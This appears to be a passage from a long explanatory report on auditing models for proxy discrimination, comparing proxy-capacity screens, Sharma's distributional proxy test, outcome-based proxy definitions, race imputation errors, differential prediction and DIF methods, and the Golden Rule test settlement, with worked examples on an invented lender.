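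The loan records came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and university. They made late repayment more common among women, so the model learned to favour men. One version of the study gave the model and the participants each applicant's gender. The other gave them the applicant's university instead, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. In both versions, the model predicted on-time repayment for 40% of the women and 60% of the men whom participants saw. Some participants also received a chart explaining each prediction by showing how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

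The explanations helped people notice that the model was unfair when it used gender directly, but made no significant difference when it used university. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, so their decisions were less fair.

Participants' written comments suggest that some missed these features because they treated the chart as information about the quality of the universities. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". Participants who had no explanations relied more on their own ideas about which universities were prestigious.

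After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told all of them that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that a common rule of thumb requires. They also told some participants in the proxy version how strongly each university was associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the results for the proxy version.

| Change | Recognition of unfairness | Gap in acceptance between men and women |
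|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | No significant change | Wider |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | No significant change | No significant change |
| Disclosing the bias and the correlation, without explanations | Better | No significant change |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | Better on one of two measures | Narrower |
| Disclosing the bias and the correlation, with explanations | Better | Narrower |
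| Adding explanations and both disclosures together | Better | No significant change |

Disclosing the correlation therefore helped people recognise the problem, but it did not reliably help them correct it. The disclosures narrowed the gap only among people whose decisions the explanations had made less fair. People who received both explanations and disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who received neither. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. Others had trouble remembering which colleges were mixed.

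An explanation of this kind shows that a university lowered an applicant's score, but not that the university is a proxy for gender. Participants had to work out that link themselves or learn it from the researchers. Many people know that some American colleges admit only women, so this proxy may be easier to recognise than most. But the participants were not loan officers, who might know more about the features or spend longer on each decision. The study also measured fairness only by comparing acceptance rates because, with invented features, no one could be certain which applicants would have repaid.

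A blunter warning might work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without relevant expertise to decide whether to grant parole, using profiles based on the COMPAS data. Participants decided alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's bias between ethnic groups. With the display, their decisions showed less bias by both ethnicity and sex than when they decided alone.

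However, the display was only marginally better than the recommendations alone. The researchers had also balanced the recommendations in advance, generated the bias figures at random, and removed the links between criminal history and race or sex from the profiles. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when told about a bias, but it does not test whether they can find a proxy.

### What reviewers can still contribute

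Comparing reviewers' judgments with statistical flags can make the reviewers look worse than they are, because some flags are false alarms. In the ACT's trials, the statistical procedure flagged about 6% of items for DIF by sex and about the same share by race and ethnicity. When Lin and Steedle simulated tests in which no item had DIF, the same procedure still flagged up to 4% of items. If the error rate is similar in real trials, as many as two thirds of the flags could be false alarms, and reviewers who found nothing wrong with those items would have been right.

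The evidence from the medical examination is more mixed. Hope and colleagues ran 5,546 tests and found 217 significant results at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about 55. This suggests that some of the DIF was real, but no single result passed the strictest correction for running so many tests. The examination board withdrew all eight questions that the researchers showed to clinicians, though the researchers accept that these may have been false positives.

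The order of the checks also makes the reviewers' task harder. ACT staff review every item for bias before the trial, so they have probably already removed or rewritten the items with obvious faults. A panel that later tries to explain the remaining flags is working on items the earlier review missed, so its failure to explain them does not show that the earlier review achieved nothing.

Better review forms might help, since Engelhard's results suggest that trained reviewers can find many of the flaws a form describes. For model features, a form could ask whether every group had the same chance to build up the record, whether the instrument works equally well for everyone, and whether the recorded outcome means the same thing in each group. These questions would have given reviewers a reason to look more closely at account history, family history and pulse oximeter readings. But they would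 help only with causes someone had already identified, and reviewers would still need data to check whether a suspected problem was real.

Replacing expert reviewers with a language model does not yet look like a solution. In *Automated item evaluation*, Maeda and Lu (2026) trained models on 52,759 test items to predict which ones a testing programme had permanently rejected. The best model had an AUC of 0.80 overall but was poor at identifying items that people had rejected over bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility, especially in English. Its performance on those items is uncertain because only 19% of the rejected items used to test it had a usable record of the reason. Maeda and Lu conclude that human review remains important for fairness.

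Judgement is also necessary after a statistical test has found a difference. *Human-Governed Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Assessment Artifacts* explains that a DIF flag does not show that an item is biased. Reviewers must still examine the content to establish whether the difference is irrelevant to what the test is supposed to measure. Items with the same DIF statistic could need different treatment. If girls do better on writing items, deleting those items would reduce the DIF, but the test would no longer measure writing. If a confusing phrase makes a mathematics item harder for one group, the developers can reword it and still test the same mathematics.

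A reviewer can sometimes find a problem that a statistical comparison would miss. If someone had tested how accurately the hospital algorithm in the previous section predicted costs for each group, they would have found little wrong. To find the problem, someone had to ask whether cost was a reasonable measure of how much care a patient needed.

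## How can a feature be tested for revealing group membership?

If a reviewer suspects that a feature stands in for race or sex, a statistician can measure the feature's proxy capacity using a sample of people whose group is known. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different results for the same feature, partly because they define a proxy differently. Tschantz found definitions based on statistical dependence, on cause and effect, and on people's intentions. A feature can therefore pass one test and fail another even if both were carried out correctly.

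### The usual screens

The table applies four common screens to the invented lender. Three quarters of its 200 borrowers in group B lack a long account history, compared with a quarter of its 800 borrowers in group A.

| Screen | What it measures | Account history and group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely two things rise and fall together along a straight line (0 is not at all, 1 is perfectly, ignoring the sign) | 0.42 |
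| Cramér's V | How far a table of categories departs from what unrelated categories would produce (0 to 1) | 0.42 |
| Mutual information | How much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the group | Removes 17% of the uncertainty |
| AUC for predicting the group | The chance that the feature ranks a random member of group B above a random member of group A (0.5 is guessing) | 0.75 |

Correlation and Cramér's V agree here, as they always do when both variables have only two values. None of the four measures has an obvious cut-off. Sharma notes that lenders often sort variables into low, medium and high risk, but regulators have not set firm thresholds for these categories.

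All four are also averages over the whole population, so they can hide a strong link that holds for only some people. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* gives the example of a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. Almost every gay person there is recorded as "never married", while straight people may be single, married, divorced or widowed. Mutual information between marital status and sexual orientation would be modest, even though someone with a marriage on record is almost certainly not gay.

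Weerts and colleagues found the entries "husband" and "wife" in the relationship column of the Adult dataset, which contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. These entries track sex, but the column's mutual information with sex was only 0.271 on a scale the researchers describe as running from 0 to 1, because other entries, such as "unmarried", dilute the score. They found the pattern by looking at the full table of entries by sex.

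### A test based on the most revealing value

In November 2026, Sharma proposed the distributional proxy test, which uses the most revealing part of a feature instead of an average. Sharma's employer, the lending company Upstart, funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods. The test has four steps.

1. Choose a group and find its share of the whole population, called the base rate.
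2. Divide the feature's values into regions. Each category can be a region, and a numerical feature can be cut into, say, ten regions with equal numbers of people.
3. Work out the group's share of the people in each region and take the highest.
4. Flag the feature if that highest share reaches a threshold.

The highest share depends on the size of the regions. It equals the base rate when one region covers everybody, and is always 100% when each person has their own region. Small regions can also reach a high share by chance, and taking the maximum favors those that do. Sharma therefore recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of the share, and leaves out values with fewer than 30 records.

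An obvious threshold would be a high fixed share, such as 95%, but small groups would rarely reach it. The reason is easiest to see in odds. If 95% of the people in a region belong to the group, the odds of membership there are 19 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

odds of membership in the region = B × odds of membership in the population,

where B is the strength of the evidence: the share of the group's members who fall in the region, divided by the share of non-members who do. (It has nothing to do with the lender's group B.) If the group makes up half the population, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so evidence of strength 19 is enough. If the group makes up 3%, the starting odds are 3 to 97, and the evidence needs a strength of about 614.

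Sharma's solution is to require the same strength of evidence for every group and let the threshold vary. For a group with base rate π, the threshold is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

| Base rate | Evidence needed to reach a fixed 95% | Threshold when the required strength is 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 76 | 82.6% |
| 50% | 19 | 95.0% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

Sharma compared the test with the usual screens on simulated data with 10,000 records, 20% of them from the group. In a "smooth ramp" feature, the group's share rose steadily with the feature's value. In a "local pocket" feature, the group was concentrated in one tenth of the records, near the middle of the range. A third feature was yes-or-no, with a "yes" for only 1% of the records. The table gives average results when the most revealing region carried evidence of strength 19.

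| Measure | Smooth ramp | Local pocket | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share in any region | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Correlation | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Cramér's V | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Mutual information | 0.204 | 0.098 | 0.009 |

Correlation stayed near zero on the local pocket, even when Sharma raised the strength of the evidence to 100. Because the pocket was near the middle of the range, members of the group had about the same average value as everyone else. AUC failed for much the same reason.

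Cramér's V and mutual information did respond to the pocket, so some average measures do register one. But the same score can reflect different strengths of evidence for different features. The rare value scored 0.16 on Cramér's V with evidence of strength 19, while a smooth ramp scored 0.17 with evidence of strength 2. Any cut-off low enough to flag the rare value would also flag the ramp.

The new test is less reliable close to its threshold. All three features were designed to have evidence of strength 19, but their average results were below the 82.6% needed for a flag. The averages exceeded 82.6% once the strength reached 40.

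In the Adult data, with the required strength set at 19, the test flagged "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged the occupation of private household service, because 94% of the 242 people in it were women. For race, it flagged countries of birth, such as Haiti and Jamaica for Black people and the Philippines, China and India for people in the Asian or Pacific Islander category. Mutual information gave a less helpful ranking. Its top feature for the Asian or Pacific Islander category was birth in the United States, which is evidence against membership. That feature scored highest because it is so common that it strongly affects the average.

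The test can flag a value even when most people with that value are outside the group. It flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other" race, although only 20% of the people born there were in that category. The category made up 0.8% of the data, so its threshold was 13.7%. A lender that penalised applicants born in the Dominican Republic would mostly affect people outside the category.

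The results also depend on which groups the auditor tests. In the marriage example, suppose that 5% of people are gay and that 30% of straight people have never married. "Never married" then multiplies the odds of being gay by only about 3.3, so a test with a required strength of 19 would not flag it. The test would flag marital status only if the auditor also tested straight people as a group, because almost everyone with a marriage on record is straight.

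The figure of 19 is only illustrative. Sharma suggests that organisations choose their own, perhaps by checking how strongly features they already accept, such as credit scores, reveal group membership. When Sharma set the required strength at 3 on Californian census records, the test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race". Among people without a high-school diploma, the cautious estimate of that group's share was 29%, just above the threshold of 28%, which would have been 72% at a required strength of 19.

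### Does the feature still predict within a group?

A feature can reveal group membership and still be a good reason for a decision, as most lenders would say of credit scores. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* therefore rejects correlation with a group as too broad a definition of a proxy. The company counts a feature as a proxy if it predicts the outcome mostly because of its link with the group. This is similar to the stricter definition that Avery and colleagues used for credit records.

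The company's test first measures how well a feature predicts default or early repayment among all applicants. It then repeats the measurement within a single demographic group and combines the two results into a score. A low score means that the feature loses most of its predictive power within the group and may be a proxy for group membership.

Upstart gives first names as an example. Suppose that people called James and Mary repay less often than people called Michael and Jessica. James and Mary were popular names in the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica in the 1990s, so the names might predict repayment only because they indicate age. If so, the difference in repayment would disappear among people of the same age.

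The two definitions give different results for some features in Upstart's lending model. Upstart and two advocacy organisations appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to monitor the model for discrimination. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the firm reported that individual features did not appear to be meaningful predictors of race or national origin. In its final report (2024), under the same title, however, it explained that some features probably could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older. Judged by proxy capacity alone, those features might be proxies for age. The firm did not treat them as proxies because it found no evidence that their predictive value came solely or largely from their link with age.

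The main objection to the outcome-based definition is that it excludes features many people regard as obvious proxies. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, describes a bank whose algorithm uses zip codes to predict repayment and so disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would probably still predict repayment among people of the same race. The outcome-based definition would therefore not count them as a proxy for race.

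The definition works better for another of Hellman's examples, a life insurer that uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. The law forbids the insurer from using genetic information, and membership in the support group predicts claims only because it indicates who is likely to have the gene.

Under another test, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination or injustice explains its correlation with the group. Zip codes would count, but the support group probably would not, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a just society. Hellman argues that the right definition depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some characteristics and not others. If so, data alone cannot determine which test to use.

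Sharma objects on more practical grounds that the outcome-based definition needs data on outcomes. The same feature could therefore be a proxy when a lender predicts default but not when it predicts something else. Lenders also observe repayment only for the applicants they accept. And a feature that reveals a person's group almost perfectly could avoid being counted as a proxy if it also predicted the outcome within the group.

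Sharma's own test has the opposite weakness. It ignores the outcome, so it can flag a feature that predicts equally well for everyone. For example, the length of someone's credit history could reveal their age but also help predict repayment among people of the same age. Neither test shows whether a particular model uses what a feature reveals about group membership.

### Both tests on the invented lender

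Lacking a long account history is three times as common in group B as in group A, so it is evidence of strength 3 for belonging to group B. Group B makes up 43% of the borrowers without a long history. With a required strength of 19, the threshold is 82.6%, so the feature easily passes Sharma's test. The threshold would exactly equal group B's 43% share if the required strength were 3.

The lender could not learn what is wrong from either setting, because the test does not use repayment records. Its result would be the same whether account history predicted repayment perfectly in group B or, as here, not at all.

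The outcome-based test does use those records. One way to measure predictive power is the odds ratio, which here is the odds of repayment with a long history divided by the odds without one. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature does not help predict repayment.

| | Repaid and defaulted, long history | Repaid and defaulted, no long history | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 580 and 70 | 240 and 110 | 3.8 |
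| Group A | 540 and 60 | 120 and 80 | 6 |
| Group B | 40 and 10 | 120 and 30 | 1 |

Account history predicts repayment better within group A than it does overall, but it has no predictive power within group B. The test therefore passes the feature for group A and flags it for group B. The flag usefully identifies the group for which the feature fails, but the feature is not a proxy for group membership. A proxy in this sense predicts repayment because the groups repay at different rates, and these groups repay at nearly the same rate. If account history predicted repayment only by indicating the group, people with a long history would repay less than one percentage point more often than people without one, but they actually repay about 20 points more often.

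For comparison, suppose that group A repaid 90% of the time and group B 60%, whether or not their members had a long account history. The odds ratio would be 2.1 for everyone combined and 1 within each group. Account history would be a proxy under the outcome-based definition, since it would predict repayment only by indicating group membership.

An auditor has to look at the groups separately to tell these two situations apart. A standard weighted average of the lender's two within-group odds ratios is 4.0, slightly higher than the 3.8 for everyone combined. An auditor who reported only that average would conclude that account history keeps all its predictive power after accounting for group membership. Formal tests of whether a feature's slope differs between groups address this problem directly.

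### Features that reveal a group together

A feature that reveals little about group membership by itself can reveal a lot when combined with another. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* explains these complex proxies with the example of a boys' school that starts admitting girls. Attendance at the school becomes a weaker indicator of a person's sex as more girls graduate. But anyone who attended and is old enough to have left before the change must be male.

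Testing features one at a time will not find such combinations. Each of the four features imagined in the previous section provides evidence of strength 2 for group B, and together they provide evidence of strength 16. This gives an 80% chance of belonging to group B, just below the 82.6% threshold. A fifth such feature would double the strength to 32 and raise the chance to 89%, even though each feature would easily pass the test by itself.

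A direct way to measure how well the features together reveal group membership is to train a second model to predict people's group from all of them. Ceccon and colleagues did this for several datasets and reported the second model's AUC. It was 0.93 for sex in the Adult data and 0.98 for ethnicity in data on crime in US communities. For race, it was only 0.69 in the COMPAS data and 0.68 in Folktables, a more recent set of census records.

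The researchers also found that strong joint proxies make label bias more harmful. They changed some favourable labels in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones, trained models on the altered labels and tested the models on the original labels. They compared how often the models correctly identified people with a favourable outcome in each group.

| Share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels changed | Gap between men and women, Adult | Gap between ethnic groups, Folktables |
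|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 5 points |
| 20% | 21 points | 5 points |
| All | 55 points | 9 points |

A model can learn to treat women worse only if it can predict to some extent who is a woman, which is much easier in the Adult data. Comparing datasets is weak evidence by itself, because they differ in many other ways. But when Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most strongly linked to the protected attribute, one at a time, the same label errors also did less damage within each of the two datasets.

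The AUC of a group-predicting model is still an average, so it could be modest even if the group of a small number of people is obvious. An auditor could look for these people by dividing everyone into regions by the model's predictions and applying Sharma's threshold to each.

Even then, a high joint capacity may be hard to avoid. If creditworthiness differs between groups, a set of features that predicts it well will probably also carry information about group membership. Sharma therefore leaves combinations of features to disparate impact testing, which compares the finished model's outcomes across groups.

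A flexible model can internally combine two ordinary inputs into something that works like a new feature, and that feature might predict race even if neither input does. Relman Colfax warned that its method could not detect such combinations and so could not rule out proxies in Upstart's model. Training a separate model to predict group membership from the same inputs could show that those inputs reveal it, but not whether the lending model uses that information.

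### When group membership is itself a guess

Testing for proxies requires data on who belongs to which group, which many organisations lack. US lenders are generally not allowed to collect race or ethnicity for loans other than mortgages, so they estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and where they live.

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Based on the surname alone, the odds that the applicant is Black are 40 to 60. Multiplying by four to account for the address gives odds of 160 to 60, or a probability of 73%. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often untrue because relatives may live near each other.

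Imputation makes Sharma's test less sensitive. In one of Sharma's examples, the group makes up half the population, and the method gives every member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. In a region where 95% of people really belong to the group, the average probability is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

The region should reach the 95% threshold but appears to fall well short of it. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold by the same calculation, using a sample of people whose group is known. The correction works only if imputation errors are unrelated to the feature. It fails for zip code because BISG uses people's addresses to guess their race.

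Errors of this kind would also make the invented lender's problem look smaller, for example if the lender had to guess each borrower's group and randomly labelled a quarter of group B as group A and the same number of people from group A as group B.

| | True groups | Imputed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence from lacking a long history | 3 | 2.2 |
| Odds ratio in group A | 6 | 5.1 |
| Odds ratio in group B | 1 | 1.6 |

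Account history now appears to have some predictive power in group B, but only because a quarter of the people labeled B actually belong to group A.

Real errors are not random, and they can also make a difference look larger. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used registration records for about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, which include self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a driver of the same zip code, age and sex with a clean record and good credit. They then imputed each voter's race from first name, surname and address.

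The method correctly labelled only 65% of the voters who had reported being Black, and it labelled another 32% of them White. It may therefore be too inaccurate for an audit, even though 74% of the voters it labelled Black had reported being Black.

The table shows how much higher the average monthly premium was for each group than for White voters.

| Group | Reported race | Effect of mixing the groups alone | Imputed race |
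|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

To isolate one effect of mislabelling, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race and then compared the imputed groups (middle column). About 22% of the voters labelled Black had reported being White, which lowered that group's average, and about 11% of those labelled White had reported being Black, which raised the White average. These errors, together with smaller ones for other groups, shrank the gap between Black and White voters from $2.66 to $1.71.

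With real premiums, however, the imputed gap was $3.42, larger than the true one, probably because the method relies partly on addresses. It is more likely to label White voters as Black if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and Black voters as White if they live in mostly White ones. The labels therefore partly reflect the neighbourhood, which also affects the premium. The researchers found more mislabelling in zip codes whose racial make-up differed most from the state's. After adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–White gap was still larger with imputed race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74), while the gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were almost the same under both methods.

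These data probably exaggerate the problem, because the premiums vary only by zip code, age and sex. Actual prices also depend on factors such as driving record, which would weaken the link with neighbourhood. Xin and colleagues studied gaps in price, not tests of features, but similar errors could affect a test of any feature that varies by area. House prices, for example, could seem to reveal race better than they do, because the imputed labels depend on where people live. The random errors in the lender example had the opposite effect, so an auditor cannot assume that imputation always makes a test too lenient or always makes it too strict.

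Xin and colleagues suggest getting better data by having trusted third parties hold people's reported race and run the comparisons without giving it to the insurer. Where that is impossible, an auditor may still be able to put a limit on the error. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, by Bharti, Yi and Sulam, shows how to do this for gaps between groups in a model's error rates. The true gap cannot be calculated from predicted groups alone, but an auditor can calculate the largest gap consistent with the data if the error rates of the group predictor are known and low enough. If this maximum is small, the true gap is also small. Bharti and colleagues advise against using a model with a large maximum until its developers have found a version with a smaller one, even though a large maximum does not prove that the model is unfair.

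## How can a feature be tested for meaning the same in each group?

A feature that reveals nothing about group membership can still predict the outcome in only one group, so a test for proxies would miss it. To find it, an auditor needs people's outcomes as well as their groups. Colleges and employers usually compare people from different groups who have the same score and check whether they later do equally well. Test developers compare people from different groups who have equal ability and check whether they are equally likely to answer an item correctly. An auditor can make both comparisons with the same records, but a feature can pass one and fail the other.

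### Comparing people with the same feature

Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, traces the usual standard for differential prediction to work by Cleary in 1968.

An analyst can check a feature for differential prediction by fitting a regression with three terms: the feature, the group, and the product of the two, called their interaction. For the invented lender, let H be 1 for people with a long account history and 0 for everyone else. Let G be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The fitted equation is

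chance of repaying = 0.60 + 0.30H + 0.20G − 0.30HG.

In group A, a long history raises the chance of repaying from 60% to 90%. The 0.20 is the difference in intercepts, which means that among people without a long history, group B repays 20 percentage points more often. The −0.30 is the difference in slopes, which means that a long history doesn't raise the chance of repaying in group B.

If only the intercepts differ, the feature is equally informative in both groups, but a rule that ignores group membership predicts too high for one group and too low for the other. If the slopes differ, the same change in the feature predicts a larger change in the outcome for one group than for the other.

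For yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians usually prefer logistic regression, which uses odds instead of percentages. The lender's odds ratios are 6 in group A and 1 in group B, and their logarithms differ by 1.79. The standard error of that difference is 0.45, the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the eight counts in the lender's table. Dividing 1.79 by the unrounded standard error gives a z-score of about 3.9. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 times.

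The data are less conclusive about group B alone. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.2, so account history might have some predictive value there. The lender can be confident only that it is much less predictive than in group A.

Real data contain differences in both intercept and slope. Tesh (1990), in *Conceptualizations of Test Bias and Adverse Impact*, followed 1,807 students in Georgia from eighth grade to tenth grade. In reading, the slopes for Black and White students were nearly identical, but the intercept was lower for Black students. A single line for both groups predicted tenth-grade scores that were too high for Black students and too low for White students. In mathematics, the slopes differed slightly, so the direction of the error depended on the student's score. Dorans, who worked for the testing company ETS, describes a similar pattern in college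 admissions. SAT scores predict higher college grades than African American students go on to earn, and high school grades overpredict by even more.

### Comparing people with the same ability

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) work in the opposite direction. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, proposed using a method that Mantel and Haenszel had published in 1959 for studies of disease. The analyst first sorts examinees into bands of similar ability, usually by their total test score. Within each band, the analyst counts how many people in each group answered the item correctly. The last step combines the bands into a common odds ratio:

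α = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n).

Here a and b are the numbers of people in the comparison group who answered correctly and incorrectly, c and d are the same numbers for the group of concern, and n is the total number of people in the band. Σ means the sum over all bands. If α is 1, equally able people in the two groups have the same odds of answering correctly, on average.

The testing industry converts this ratio into a score, D = −2.35 × ln(α), which is negative when the item favours the comparison group. Maeda and Lu give the usual ratings for D.

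| Rating | Size of D, ignoring its sign | Odds ratio at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 | |
| B, intermediate | At least 1 and significantly different from 0, but short of a C | 1.53 |
| C, large | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 | 1.89 |

For the invented lender, a long account history serves as the correct answer and repayment as the measure of ability, so there are only two bands. Among people who repaid, 540 in group A had a long history and 120 did not, compared with 40 and 120 in group B, which gives an odds ratio of 13.5. Among people who defaulted, the numbers are 60 and 80 in group A and 10 and 30 in group B, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. The common odds ratio is about 8.6 in group A's favour, and D is −5.1, far beyond the boundary for a large difference.

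This result confirms that good payers in group B are much less likely to have the record the lender wants, but it does not show that account history predicts repayment differently in the two groups. The table compares the original example with two variations from the first section.

| Version | Odds ratio between history and repayment, groups A and B | Odds ratio between groups, people who repaid and people who defaulted | Common odds ratio |
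|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 and 1 | 13.5 and 2.25 | 8.6 |
| Group B repays at the same rates as group A, with and without a long history | 6 and 6 | 9 and 9 | 9.0 |
| Three quarters of group B have a long history, which still does not predict repayment there | 6 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.25 | 0.96 |

In the second version, account history predicts repayment equally well in both groups, but the common odds ratio is even larger than in the original. It is large because far fewer people in group B have a long history.

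The third version has the opposite problem. Account history is useless in group B, but D is only 0.1, which counts as negligible. A long history is more common in group A among people who repaid, but more common in group B among people who defaulted. These differences run in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel in the common odds ratio. The same thing can happen with a test item that is harder for one group among weak students but easier for that group among strong ones.

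An analyst can find crossing effects by comparing the bands. In the original example, 13.5 divided by 2.25 is 6, which equals the ratio between the two groups' odds ratios for repayment because both calculations use the same eight counts. A test of whether the bands differ also gives the same z-score of 3.9. With many bands, the analyst can use logistic regression with an interaction between group and ability. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* lists logistic regression alongside the Mantel-Haenszel method.

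The regression on repayment is therefore the better test for a lender that wants to know whether a feature predicts equally well for everyone. The matched comparison is also useful, but it tests whether people who would repay have the same chance of having a favorable value on the feature. Dorans similarly says that a DIF analysis tests whether an item measures the same thing in each group, but cannot show whether colleges use the scores fairly.

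### The Golden Rule settlement

Matching people before comparing them was central to a long dispute over an insurance exam. In October 1975, Illinois began using a new licensing test for insurance agents, developed by Educational Testing Service (ETS). According to the chief executive of the Golden Rule Insurance Company, only about 31% of candidates passed at first, compared with 60% to 70% on the previous test, and Black candidates did even worse. In 1976 the company and five people who had failed, three of them Black, sued ETS and the state insurance department.

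According to Tesh, ETS then changed the test and the overall pass rate rose to at least 70%, but the plaintiffs continued their case over the test's effect on Black candidates. A trial court dismissed the suit twice. In 1980 an appeals court sent it back for trial, though it doubted that the plaintiffs could prove their claims. The parties settled in November 1984. ETS admitted no wrongdoing. It also paid no damages or legal fees, according to *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984).

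The settlement changed how ETS chose questions. Within each content area, a question qualified for preferred use if it met two conditions, with some allowance for chance:

- at least 40% of Black examinees, of White examinees and of all examinees answered it correctly;
- the percentages of Black and White examinees who answered correctly differed by no more than 15 points.

ETS had to use the qualifying questions with the smallest gaps first, and could use other questions only when the qualifying ones ran out. It also agreed to try out new questions before scoring them and to publish results by race every year. In the first published results, for 1985, 83% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. On the accident and health exam, the figures were 74% and 41%.

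Legislators in several states soon proposed similar rules for other tests, including admissions tests. A settlement over teacher certification in Alabama favored questions with a gap of no more than 5 points. In 1987 the president of ETS publicly called the Illinois agreement a mistake.

The main objection is that a raw gap does not show bias, because one group may know more about the subject. Choosing questions with small gaps can therefore remove good questions. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another know a topic. On a good question, people who know the topic answer correctly 90% of the time, and people who don't answer correctly 30% of the time. The groups' rates are then 78% and 60%, and the 18-point gap exceeds the 15-point limit. On a poor question, those who know the topic answer correctly 70% of the time and those who don't 50%, so the gap is only 6 points. Neither question has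 any DIF, but ETS would have to prefer the poor one.

Very hard questions also tend to have small gaps between groups. Dorans compares them to a high jump with the bar set at 8 feet. Nobody clears it, so the groups don't differ, but the result can't be used to tell how high anyone can jump.

### What happened to the tests

Linn and Drasgow (1987), in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, applied the rule to the SAT and concluded that it was ineffective at detecting biased items and could make the test less reliable and less valid. Only 25 of the 85 verbal items met both conditions. Many of the rejected items were difficult, and Black and White students did about equally well on them, so the rule could even have widened the gap in average scores.

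In Marco's simulations with the SAT, which Tesh summarises, the gaps were largest on items of middle difficulty. These items usually contribute most to a test's reliability, which is how consistently it would rank the same people if they took it again. A simulated verbal test built under a version of the rule had a reliability of 0.82 for Black students and 0.85 for White students, down from 0.89 and 0.90. The mathematics test was barely affected.

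Hackett, Holland and colleagues (1987), in *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*, built tests with small score gaps between the two groups and gave them to real examinees. The tests kept the same content and average difficulty, but reliability fell from 0.77 to 0.71 on one test and from 0.69 to 0.58 on another. Only 64 Black examinees took the small-gap versions, so the results for Black examinees alone are uncertain.

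Tesh tested whether the rule also harmed prediction. Rebuilding the Georgia tests with only qualifying items reduced the gap in average scores, but the eighth-grade tests then predicted tenth-grade results less well for both Black and White students. Differential prediction also got worse, as using a single prediction line for everyone produced larger errors.

### The case for the settlement

Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) offer the fullest defence of the rule in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*. Shapiro had advised Golden Rule, and Slutsky and Watt were its lawyers. They reply that the rule does not depend on any assumption about why a gap exists. If two questions cover the same material equally well, they argue, fairness requires choosing the one with the smaller gap, whatever its cause.

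They also report that the settlement worked in Illinois. After accounting for education, they found that Black candidates' pass rates rose significantly between 1985 and 1987, while White candidates' rates did not change significantly. The average gap per question was 10.1 points on one older form of the life insurance test and 6.8 points on one new form. The new questions separated strong candidates from weak ones about as well as the old questions did. The average correlation between a question and the total score was about 0.46 across six older forms and 0.45 across four new ones.

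The president of ETS disagreed that the rule had reduced the gap, and changes in who took the test could also explain any narrowing between the two years compared. The rule may have done little harm in Illinois because it changed relatively little. ETS told Toch that the "overwhelming majority" of questions on the Illinois exam already met the conditions, whereas most SAT items did not. Shapiro and colleagues also complain that ETS put its usual criteria, such as a set mix of difficulty levels, ahead of the new rule.

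Shapiro and colleagues make a stronger case against DIF testing. The method matches people by total score, which assumes that the test as a whole is fair. If every question is equally biased, members of one group might score 10% lower than equally knowledgeable members of another. The analyst would then match them with members of the other group who know 10% less, find that the matched groups do equally well on each question, and report no DIF.

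They add that ordinary test development could make such bias worse. In their example, two groups are equally able, but 20 of a test's 100 questions favour the first group. Those 20 tend to correlate best with the total score, because the total contains some of the same bias. Developers who keep the questions with the highest correlations will therefore tend to keep the biased ones.

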